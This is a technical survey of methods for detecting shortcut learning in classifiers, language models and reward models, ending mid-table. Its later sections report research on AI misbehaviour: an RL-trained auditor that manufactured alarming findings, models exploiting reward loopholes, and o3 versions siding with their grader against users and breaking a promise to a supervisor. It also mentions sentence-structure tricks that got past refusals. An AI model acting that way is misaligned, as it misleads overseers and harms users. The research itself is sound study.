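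To solve this, the researchers rewrote the review a second time so that it began with a vowel again. It still scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero. Both rewrites had clean spelling, so comparing them cancelled out the effect of the spelling corrections. Over the whole dataset, as the researchers added more errors, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero while the estimate from one rewrite grew steadily worse. The method works if the rewriter makes the same incidental changes in both directions and those changes do not alter the effect of the feature.

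Editing an image can also leave an invisible trace. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) warns that a meaningless pattern of pixels may fool both the model and the classifiers that check the edit. A person should therefore look at a sample of the edited images, but may still miss a faint pattern.

Some features are hard to change alone. The same paper describes edits to face photographs that changed hair colour, gender and makeup together. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) reports that an edit to a chest X-ray can add the requested disease but also move a medical device. In a table, changing one entry is easy but may produce an impossible person. If an auditor changes an applicant's age from 60 to 20 but leaves 35 years of employment, the model's output is weak evidence of how it treats real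 young applicants. Changing both entries gives a realistic case, but the test then measures their joint effect.

Changing one feature at a time can miss a model's reliance on it if another feature produces the same output. Suppose a model predicts illness if a scan has either a hospital tag or a metal token, and every scan from the emergency ward has both. Removing either one from these scans doesn't change the prediction because the other remains, so an auditor who ran only these tests would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. Removing both together, or adding each separately to scans that have neither, would reveal the reliance.

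This may explain a result that UNMASK presents as a success. On film reviews, the program tested 13 patterns made of words such as "terrible" and "superb", and removing them changed BERT's output by less than one percentage point on average. The paper concludes that BERT does not exploit these patterns. But a review that is still negative without the word "terrible" must express its opinion in other words, so BERT could have relied on "terrible" in the original review and on the other words once it was removed. The token-based method has the same weakness because it never removes two tokens together.

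Removing several features together causes the opposite error by making a feature with no significant effect of its own appear to matter. In a test on toxic comments, UNMASK removed patterns together when they occurred in the same comment, and all ten patterns appeared to matter. When it removed them one at a time, one of the ten no longer had a significant effect on BERT.

Finally, an edit may change the correct answer, and then even a perfect model's output should change. A reviewer who checked 50 of UNMASK's edited sentence pairs found that 45 clearly kept their label, while five had shifted in meaning, for example from "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten changed the correct answer and the model's probability fell by 70 percentage points on those, the average would fall by seven points even if the model used no shortcut, which is as large as the weaker effects found for BERT. But changed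 answers probably don't explain the effects for the three patterns that only BERT used, because RoBERTa's output hardly changed on the same edits. RoBERTa is the more accurate model, so its output should change at least as much as BERT's when the correct answer changes.

### Effects on the output and effects in the world

In the asthma example, changing the entry from "no" to "yes" lowers the model's estimated risk of death by three percentage points. This correctly describes the model, but it does not show that asthma protects people. The test measures only how the model's estimate changes when the record is edited. Finding the effect of asthma or its treatment requires evidence about patients.

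The same caution applies to edited images. Xing and colleagues treat changing a patient's age or sex as a question about how the X-ray would look, not as a medical action. Editing out the fluid around the lungs can likewise show how a classifier responds to fluid, but not how a patient would respond to having it drained.

Nor does a large effect make a feature spurious. Erasing the shadow from a diseased lung should also change the model's answer.

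## Looking inside the model for features it should not use

An intervention test can confirm that a model uses a feature, but only if someone already suspects it. An auditor who has the model's parameters as well as its outputs can look inside the model for features to test. Methods for this estimate which parts of the input, the network's internal activity or the training data contributed most to an output.

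### Attribution maps

An attribution map gives each part of an input a score that estimates how much that part contributed to the output. For images, software usually shows the scores as a heatmap. The simplest kind of map uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter.

The gradient can mislead because it measures only the effect of small changes. Suppose a model's score for illness equals the brightness of a hospital tag up to a brightness of 1, then stays level. If a scan's tag has a brightness of 2, dimming it slightly doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero even though the tag produced the whole score. The integrated gradients method starts from a blank image, brightens it in small steps until it matches the scan, and averages the gradients along the way. The tag's gradient is 1 for half the steps and 0 for the rest, so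 the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the tag's brightness of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is the whole score.

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the units of the last layer according to how much each contributed, then divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it, and so on back to the pixels. If a unit has a share of 6 and received inputs of 2 and 1, those inputs get 4 and 2. The pixel scores therefore add up to the output score.

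Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied this method to two classifiers that both did well on a standard photo collection. For pictures of horses, the maps for one classifier, a neural network, highlighted the horse and rider. The maps for the other, an older type of classifier, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. The tags had gone unnoticed in the collection of 9,963 images.

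The researchers then edited the pictures and confirmed that the older classifier relied on the tag, as the map had indicated. Cutting out the tag weakened the older classifier's decision but barely affected the network's, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

### Clustering maps to find separate strategies

Reading maps one at a time is slow, and averaging them can hide a shortcut that only some images contain. If a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag and the tag receives 80% of the relevance in those pictures, it receives only 16% in the average map. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the maps into groups:

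1. It computes an attribution map for every image of interest, such as all the pictures of horses.
2. It shrinks the maps to the same small size.
3. It links each map to similar ones and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. It estimates the number of groups from the eigenvalues of the table of links. A large jump between one eigenvalue and the next indicates well-separated groups.

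A person then looks at examples from each group. For the older classifier, SpRAy found four strategies for recognising horses. One used the horse and rider, and another used wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The other two used the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. The tag probably formed two groups because SpRAy compares maps by position. A shortcut that appears in a different place in every image might therefore not form a group.

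SpRAy also found a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 types of object. The neural network accepted only square images, so the software padded the edges of each photograph. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting the maps as points on a two-dimensional chart, where a person can see the groups. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes a simple check with handwritten digits, in which half of the zeros were red and all other digits were white. The maps for the zeros formed two clear groups, one based on colour and one on shape. Groups in real data are often harder to interpret,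 and SpRAy can miss rare ones.

A newer method locates shortcuts based on an attribute the auditor already suspects, such as a patient's sex. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) compares maps from the audited model with maps from two others. One predicts the suspected attribute, and the other does the audited model's task but was trained on data roughly balanced for that attribute. If the audited model's map resembles the attribute model's map in ways that the balanced model's map does not explain, the method treats the shared regions as evidence of a shortcut.

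Achara and colleagues then group images by where this evidence lies. The groups had different error rates, so an auditor could inspect the riskiest images first. But the method requires labels for the suspected attribute, so it can't find a shortcut nobody has thought of.

### Concept directions and influential training examples

A probe can show that a network's internal activity contains information about a hospital tag, but not that the output depends on it. An auditor can test for that dependence with a concept activation vector. The auditor collects images with and without tags, records the activity they produce in one layer, and trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's weights give the vector, a direction in which activity becomes more "tag-like". The auditor then checks whether moving a scan's activity in that direction raises the model's score for illness.

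Suppose a layer has only two units, the tag direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient of the illness score is (2, −1). Moving towards "tag" raises the score at a rate of 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so the tag counts as evidence of illness for this scan. TCAV, the standard version of the method, reports the share of a class's images for which this rate is positive. A direction can also give a high share by chance, so Adebayo and colleagues trained the simple classifier 100 times and tested whether the result was statistically significant.

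Influence ranking estimates how much the model's error on one test case would change if one training example had slightly more weight in training, and ranks the training examples by that effect. The formula is −gₜᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, where gₜ and gᵢ are the gradients of the error on the test case and the training example with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error with respect to those parameters. If the most influential examples for a tagged scan all have tags too, the auditor has reason to suspect that the model is relying on the tag.

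H is enormous for a deep network, and the estimates can be inaccurate. Adebayo and colleagues therefore trained a simpler model to imitate the network and computed influence for that model instead. The simpler model's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's.

Both methods depend on what the auditor chooses to examine. TCAV tests only concepts for which someone has collected examples, and influence ranking is unlikely to reveal a tag unless the auditor starts from a tagged scan.

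### An experiment with planted shortcuts

Adebayo and colleagues tested all three types of explanation on models that, according to their spurious score, relied on a planted tag, stripe or blurred background, and on normal models for comparison. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified ten breeds of dog. For each condition, the researchers trained five copies from different random starts.

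They compared attribution maps with an index of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. Their three measures were:

- **Known signal:** the similarity between a defective model's map of an image containing the artefact and an ideal map that highlights only the artefact. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern:** the similarity between a defective model's map and a normal model's map when the image does not contain the artefact. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would alert a user.
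- **False alarm:** the similarity between the two models' maps when the image does contain the artefact. A high value is bad, because the normal model would look defective too.

SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network.

| Artefact and method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
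|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | 0.65–0.67 | 0.35–0.39 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Tag: guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Blur: gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | 0.19–0.21 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.47–0.49 |
| Blur: guided backpropagation | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted a visible tag reasonably well but failed on the blur, even when the researchers knew where to look. They also highlighted tags that a model did not use. For normal models, which did not rely on the tag, the similarity to the ideal map of the tag was still 0.46 to 0.61 on hand X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 on dogs. Guided backpropagation was best at highlighting a tag that mattered but worst for false alarms. One likely reason is that methods of this type can produce nearly the same map whatever the network's upper layers have learned.

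The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning of an unknown tag, but values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the defective and normal models' maps looked quite different. The better argument for their conclusion is that an auditor usually has no normal model for comparison. The measure also assumes that none of the auditor's images contain the artefact. This is realistic if the auditor uses clean images from another hospital, but Lapuschkin and colleagues found the copyright tag because their images included it.

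When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripe and the blur, TCAV detected the first two but not the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the maps. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they found no significant difference between defective and normal models. An automatic method that cuts images into segments and treats these as candidate concepts isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

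For influence ranking, the researchers had to start from an image that contained the artefact. If the model was defective, more of the top-ranked training examples also contained the artefact. But defective models also scored higher on a common quality measure for these rankings, the share of top examples from the test image's own class. A user who relied on that measure could trust a defective model more than a normal one.

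### What 200 users concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. Participants saw the model's predictions, either alone or with one type of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

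| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that saw concept scores rejected the defective model, and it did so only when given a warning. The scores included the planted artefact by name.

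Among people without a warning, each type of explanation lowered the median rating of the defective model from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change. With maps and concept scores, the normal model's median stayed at 4, so participants who saw these may have noticed that something was wrong with the defective model. Influential examples lowered the normal model's rating just as much, so they did not help people tell the two apart. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, and an organisation that gets a lukewarm review may well deploy the model anyway.

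### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut even if people can't see it. For each planted artefact (a small square, a stripe or random noise), they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a detector on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 60 models, where guessing would be right half the time.

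On one set of simple shapes, the detector was right 72% to 83% of the time with attribution maps and 80% to 89% with influential examples. On another set, it was right at least 98% of the time with maps. For the square, it was right 100% of the time with maps even on images that did not contain the square and belonged to classes unconnected with it. A person looking at those maps would have seen no obvious sign of a problem.

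The reply also shows a weakness in the similarity measures. In a toy example, Cardozo and colleagues replaced the maps with pure noise, and the known-signal measure still gave 0.965, compared with 1.0 for perfect maps. Adebayo and colleagues' numbers may therefore be a poor guide to how useful a map is. This criticism does not affect the user study, which does not depend on those measures.

The reply has limited practical use. The detector needed explanations from 70 models that its makers had deliberately trained to use the same artefact. An auditor who knows the artefact well enough to train models to use it can paste it onto some images and test the audited model directly. Cardozo and colleagues do not show that a detector trained on squares would recognise a model that relies on stripes, which is closer to what an auditor needs. Their result is a reason to develop better tools, but it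 doesn't make today's heatmaps easier to read.

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many developers now start from a foundation model that learned from images without labels for any particular task. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts in such models. They used BiLRP, an existing extension of relevance propagation that explains why a model gives two images similar embeddings. BiLRP divides the similarity score among pairs of features, one from each image.

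They applied it to PubMedCLIP, a medical foundation model, using X-rays from two sources. Pairs of COVID-19 images had similar embeddings partly because both images had text printed on them. A classifier built on these embeddings had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on ill and healthy patients) of 88.6%. It correctly classified every image from the US National Institutes of Health, none of which showed COVID-19. The other source had both kinds of patient, and the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of those without the disease. Comparing results from the two sources would also have revealed the problem, but the maps revealed it without any record of where the images came from.

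General-purpose models had similar weaknesses. CLIP, which learned by matching images with captions, relied partly on a logo to recognise garbage trucks. Adding the logo to every picture of a truck lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%.

Another of their examples involved a feature that an ordinary heatmap can't show clearly. A simple model for finding manufacturing defects compared each product image with images of defect-free products. Its heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects but also gave some weight to the background. Kauffmann and colleagues then divided the scores by level of detail as well as by position, and found that most of the background's contribution came from very fine detail.

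This suggested that a change in image processing might break the model. When the researchers switched to a resizing method that smooths out fine detail, the model missed 26% of defects instead of 4%, even though the images were better quality. A map that separates levels of detail might also help with a blurred background, since blurring removes fine detail, but an auditor would have to think to make one.

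### Finding and naming suspects automatically

Two methods from 2026 reduce the guessing. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) start from a model's mistakes and need no labels for the suspected shortcut. They cut images into patches and break down the activity the patches produce in one layer into about ten recurring parts, which they call concepts. For each mistake, they then calculate how the activity would have to change to make the right answer more likely.

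Suppose a model tells waterbirds from landbirds partly by the background. The calculation tends to add the "water" concept when correcting waterbirds that the model called landbirds, and to remove it when correcting landbirds that the model called waterbirds. A concept's score is the average of how much more often it is active after correction in the first group and how much less often it is active after correction in the second.

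For example, if the water concept is active in 4 of 40 missed waterbirds before the correction and 32 after it, the first figure is 0.70. If it is active in 45 of 50 false waterbirds before and 20 after, the second figure is 0.50. The score is then 0.60, above Vitry and colleagues' cut-off of 0.55. The concept for the bird itself should score lower, because a missed waterbird already looks like a waterbird.

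On Waterbirds, the concepts above the cut-off mostly represented backgrounds. Removing them from the model's activity, without retraining, raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%. Removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 43.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, but the concepts only weakly matched gender, the suspected feature. Some appeared to represent hair shape and length, which may be partial clues to gender.

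The method still needs images with correct class labels and enough mistakes to analyse. As with slice discovery, a shortcut that never fails in the auditor's data leaves no mistakes to find. Even after the repair, the model misclassified more than a third of the images in the worst-performing group in Waterbirds.

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) automates the step of describing a suspected shortcut in words. A program silences parts of a recording to find which moments most affect a classifier's output, and keeps only the top 10%. Six audio-language models describe what remains. For each of these models, a language model then reduces the descriptions of 30 recordings to five concepts per class, and the program keeps the concepts that appear for at least three of the six.

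The researchers trained classifiers on recordings in which one sound always accompanied another, such as laughter with applause. Tests without the accompanying sound showed that four of five classifiers had learned to rely on it. For example, average recall for the sound of liquids fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when no woman was speaking in the background.

The program correctly named laughter, male speech and speaking as three of the four shortcuts. It described the fourth, wind in recordings of birds, only as "continuous sound". One of the six audio-language models identified all four shortcuts on its own, so requiring three models to agree can remove useful detail along with errors.

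The program did not report an accompanying sound for the fifth classifier or for any of five others trained on clean recordings. This is encouraging, but six cases are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of almost 40%. The program also reported some unexpected concepts, such as "explosion" and "crowd noise" for applause. "Explosion" was probably a misdescription, but "crowd noise" may have been a real shortcut, since 21 of the 30 applause recordings had labels related to crowds. Someone therefore has to listen to the recordings before acting on the list.

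### Sparse autoencoders and descriptions in words

Ten concepts are too few to describe a large language model, so a sparse autoencoder is used to break the model's activity into many more features. It is a small extra network trained on one layer of the model. It converts the layer's activity, a list of numbers a, into a much longer list of features f, most of which must be zero for any given input, and then reconstructs a from f. In a common version, training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λΣ|fᵢ|, where â is the reconstruction. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them.

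The auditor or a language model names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Suppose one feature responds to hospital tags and has a strength of 3 on a scan. To switch it off, the auditor subtracts 3 times that feature's direction from the layer's activity and runs the rest of the model as usual. If the predicted probability of illness falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the output depended on whatever that direction represents.

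Switching off a feature changes the model's internal activity instead of the image, so testers don't have to edit a pacemaker out of an X-ray. But the feature's name may be wrong or incomplete. If a feature named "pacemaker" also responds to other bright marks, switching it off removes the response to those too. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) found that image networks only partly separate spurious features from others, and that the degree of separation varies with the type of network. An auditor should therefore check that the model is still accurate on ordinary cases, and compare the result with the effect of switching off other features of similar strength.

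Researchers once hoped to explain whole networks, with sparse autoencoders as a central tool, but some leading teams have lowered that ambition. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. In December 2025, it announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to solving specific problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

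Other current tools translate a language model's internal activity into words. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* uses one network to describe the activity in text and another to reconstruct it from that text alone. Training rewards both networks for an accurate reconstruction. The descriptions became more informative during training, but an accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. The second network might recover the activity from wording that would mislead a human reader.

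Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts in a model's middle layers by averaging gradients over many positions in a text, but some positions add a lot of noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version in *Circuits Updates* in October 2026. It groups similar activity and gives little weight to the groups that produce poor readings. They present the result as preliminary.

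In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had shifted its focus from understanding networks completely to work likely to improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that monitor a model's internal activity directly. These techniques are meant to detect unwanted behaviour rather than shortcuts such as hospital tags, but an auditor of a classifier also needs to evaluate a tool before relying on it, for example by planting a known shortcut and checking that the tool finds it.

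### When to use these methods

An auditor who has no suspected features, or who doubts that the list of them is complete, can use these methods to find candidates. Clustering attribution maps is a good start for images, provided that some of the images contain the shortcut. If the model makes enough mistakes, gradient probes can add more candidates. The auditor should then edit each suspected feature and measure the effect, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag.

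This second step is needed because the maps raise false alarms. Suppose an auditor has 100 visible features to check and the model uses 20 of them. If the maps highlight 90% of the features in use and half of the others, they will highlight 18 that the model uses and 40 that it doesn't. The model then uses only 31% of the highlighted features, whether as shortcuts or as legitimate evidence, but it uses only two of the 42 that aren't highlighted. The maps therefore help the auditor decide what to test first.

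The methods can also support a suspicion that a model relies on a known, visible feature. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attribution maps on images that contain the feature, for the class it accompanies in the training data. TCAV needs examples of the feature and should test the same class. A positive TCAV result is stronger evidence than a highlighted patch on a map, because TCAV raised fewer false alarms.

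A normal-looking heatmap is not evidence that a model ignores a blurred background, scanner grain or another feature that covers much of the image. The auditor can blur the backgrounds of 400 images and count how many answers change, which takes less work than interpreting 400 heatmaps and doesn't require access to the model's parameters.

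## Testing language models and the reward models that train them

An auditor of the chest-scan classifier can find out which hospital supplied the training scans and test the model on scans from another. This kind of test rarely works for a language model. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the open model OLMo-2, and many companies keep the contents secret. A question that looks new may have been online for years, so it is hard to show that any question lies outside the training distribution.

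The tasks are also open-ended. A language model may write a page of advice, whereas a classifier answers "ill" or "healthy", so evaluators have to decide what makes an answer correct before they can count errors.

### Changing the question in a known way

Auditors can avoid part of the problem by changing existing questions in ways that have a known effect on the correct answer.

| Change | Right response | What a failure suggests |
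|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | Same answer | Reliance on familiar wording |
| Add an irrelevant fact | Same answer | Reliance on surface details |
| Swap a person's name | Same answer | Reliance on the name, or on the sex or ethnic group it implies |
| Replace the correct option with "none of the others" | The new option | Recognition of the old option |
| Remove an image the question depends on | "Cannot tell" | Guessing from the text |

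These are intervention tests, so an edit can mislead here too. Replacing the correct option makes a question harder, because the model must now rule out every other option instead of recognising the correct one. If human experts lose as much accuracy on the edited questions as the model does, the added difficulty may explain the model's drop.

Auditors can also test a model on material published after its developers finished collecting data, such as a new exam. This rules out recall of the exact questions, but the new exam may share authors and habits of phrasing with earlier ones.

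Many language models choose their words partly at random, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers. Suppose a model gets 450 of 500 questions right, but only 420 after they are reworded, because 40 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by six percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points, and 10% of the answers changed between right and wrong. If asking the original questions twice changes 6% of the answers, equally in both directions, then chance explains most of the changed answers but not the drop in accuracy.

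The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which researchers at Apple published in 2024. They changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems, and in one version also added an irrelevant detail, such as some of the kiwis in a basket being small. Some models subtracted the small kiwis, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. Leading models now do research-level mathematics, so those scores are out of date, but auditors can use the method in any subject where they can tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

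### Sentence structure as a cue to the subject

Rewording can expose a shortcut that few people would think to list. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) examines shortcuts based on a sentence's syntactic template, which is its sequence of parts of speech. If most geography questions in the training data share a template, a model can learn to treat that template as a sign of geography. In the paper's opening example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same structure but no meaning.

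To find out whether training can produce this shortcut, they built 21,606 examples from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, and tied each subject to its own sentence structures. They trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on these examples, then tested them on facts written in the right subject's structure and in a different subject's. The table shows how often the largest model gave the original answer.

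| Wording | Right subject's structure | Another subject's structure |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

Another subject's structure lowered the largest model's accuracy from 94% to 40%, while paraphrases with a new structure lowered it by only 10 points. So most of the 54-point loss probably came from the link between structure and subject, rather than from a general difficulty with unfamiliar sentences. In the smallest model, paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy from 93% to 53%, and another subject's structure lowered it to 42%, so unfamiliar wording may explain most of the fall there.

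The antonym row shows that the largest model gave the same answer when the words meant the opposite. But sentence structure alone was seldom enough to produce the original answer, which the model gave for only 13% of the meaningless sentences. The example "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is therefore striking but atypical.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models as their developers released them. They looked for good performance when the meaning stays the same, combined with a large drop when the structure comes from another subject. OLMo-2-7B showed both on a task about the mood of tweets, falling from 85% to 48% with synonyms. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 61% to 46%.

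The evidence for Llama-4-Maverick is weak. On the tweets, it got only 33% right with synonyms, whichever structure the prompt had, so it did not show the first sign. All its scores on that task are also multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests they come from very few prompts. On the other task, its accuracy hardly changed.

The same kind of shortcut can affect safety. The researchers used links between sentence structure and subject matter to get around refusals of harmful requests in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and GPT-4o. A developer who tests refusals with one style of request may therefore miss failures that appear with another.

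### Stress tests of medical benchmarks

Medical exam questions have known answers, which makes them convenient for ranking models and easy to edit. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), from Microsoft Research, stress-tested six leading models on six widely used benchmarks that combine text and images. The models often answered correctly even after the researchers removed the image, and they changed their answers when the prompt was trivially altered. Newer models scored higher than older ones but could be just as brittle.

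Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions with four options each, and a model gets 720 right with the images and 560 right without them. Guessing would get 250 right, so the model keeps about two thirds of its advantage over guessing without the images. This test resembles the partial-input baseline, except that the auditor tests the finished model instead of training a new one.

Some of that advantage may be legitimate, because a history of cough and fever makes pneumonia more likely before anyone looks at an X-ray. Having clinicians answer the same questions without the images can show how many are answerable from the text alone. Either way, a benchmark that a model can largely pass without images is a poor measure of how well it reads them.

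The weaknesses differ from model to model. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) added pressures such as emotional language and contradictions to medical cases. Emotional language lowered GPT-5's score on one of the study's measures from 6.53 to 3.98, the largest fall among four leading models. In 5 of 40 cases with a contradiction, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement while DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max kept theirs. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 26%.

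All four models did equally well at deciding which problem was most urgent, and only about 5% of those judgements changed under stress. An auditor who tested only that task would have found no difference between them. Newer models from the same companies have since replaced all four, and the results do not show whether the replacements share GPT-5's weakness.

### How a reward model passes on its preferences

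Some shortcuts come from the way developers score answers during training. A language model first learns to predict text, then goes through post-training to make it more useful. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes a recipe in which the model writes new answers over many rounds, and a reward model or a language model acting as a judge scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the reward model influences what the language model learns.

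Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. In the standard version, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. If people tended to mark longer answers as better, perhaps because careful answers are often long, the reward model can learn to reward length itself. It can learn to reward agreement with the user in the same way.

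Post-training can turn a mild preference in the reward model into a strong one in the trained model. A common form of post-training maximises the reward model's score, r, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a short or a long answer, both correct, and the reward model scores the long one 0.6 higher. By the formula above, that corresponds to people preferring the long answer about 65% of the time. With β = 0.2, the long answer's odds increase by a factor of e³, or about 20, and the trained model gives it about 95% of the time.

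To test whether a reward model favors a trait such as length or agreement with the user, an auditor gives it pairs of answers that differ only in that trait. For length, the auditor pads one answer without adding information. For agreement, a user states an opinion, and one answer endorses it while the other politely disagrees. If the padded answer scores higher in 150 of 200 pairs, the reward model prefers it 75% of the time, with a margin of error of six percentage points. Pairs in which the padded answer is also wrong show whether length can outweigh correctness. Automatic rewriting can change other traits as well, so Reber and colleagues rewrote each text twice when they tested reward models.

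The auditor should then test the language model that the reward model helped to train. To check whether it simply agrees with users, the auditor can ask the same factual question twice, with the user leaning towards a different answer each time. A model that endorses both answers has learned to agree with the user. If the auditor doesn't know which traits to test, a program can look for candidates. *UNMASK*, for example, found surface patterns in RewardBench2, a collection of preference data, but the auditor still has to run a paired test for any pattern found in the data.

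A flawed scoring method can make even a model trained to audit other models unreliable. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models for bad behaviour. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more common. One scoring method rewarded alarming findings, and another rewarded success with models in which the researchers had planted a hidden behaviour. Under these methods, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established.

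Asking a judge to compare two investigations of the same model worked better. The researchers also had to include harmless models with no hidden behaviour, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. When every model in training has a hidden behaviour, an auditor can learn to report one without investigating. With harmless models in half of the training, Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6. Haiku also scored 99.6 on a measure of avoiding false alarms.

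A score can be flawed even without a reward model. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with deliberate loopholes, such as a misleading measure of success or a chance to tamper with the reward. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

### Models that side with their grader

Each of these shortcuts is specific to one scoring method. A model could also learn a more general shortcut, which is to work out which outputs the grader (whatever automated process scores them) will reward and produce those. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking and measure it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

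Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking, because a model that serves the grader and one that serves its developers behave identically whenever the two want the same thing. Stating a conflict in the prompt is unreliable too, since a capable model may recognise a test and act on what it expects the tester to want. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the beliefs through training. In one version, they worked as follows:

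1. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and papers in which OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code while users prefer double ones.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used single quotation marks.

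If the first copy uses single marks more often than the second, the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The two preferences must conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users share it.

To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the copy trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned that way, so a single result in favour of the grader is weaker evidence than a change between two versions of a model.

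The researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Their main result is that, over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader.

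The researchers then studied honesty instead of quotation marks. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and keeping the promise meant failing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
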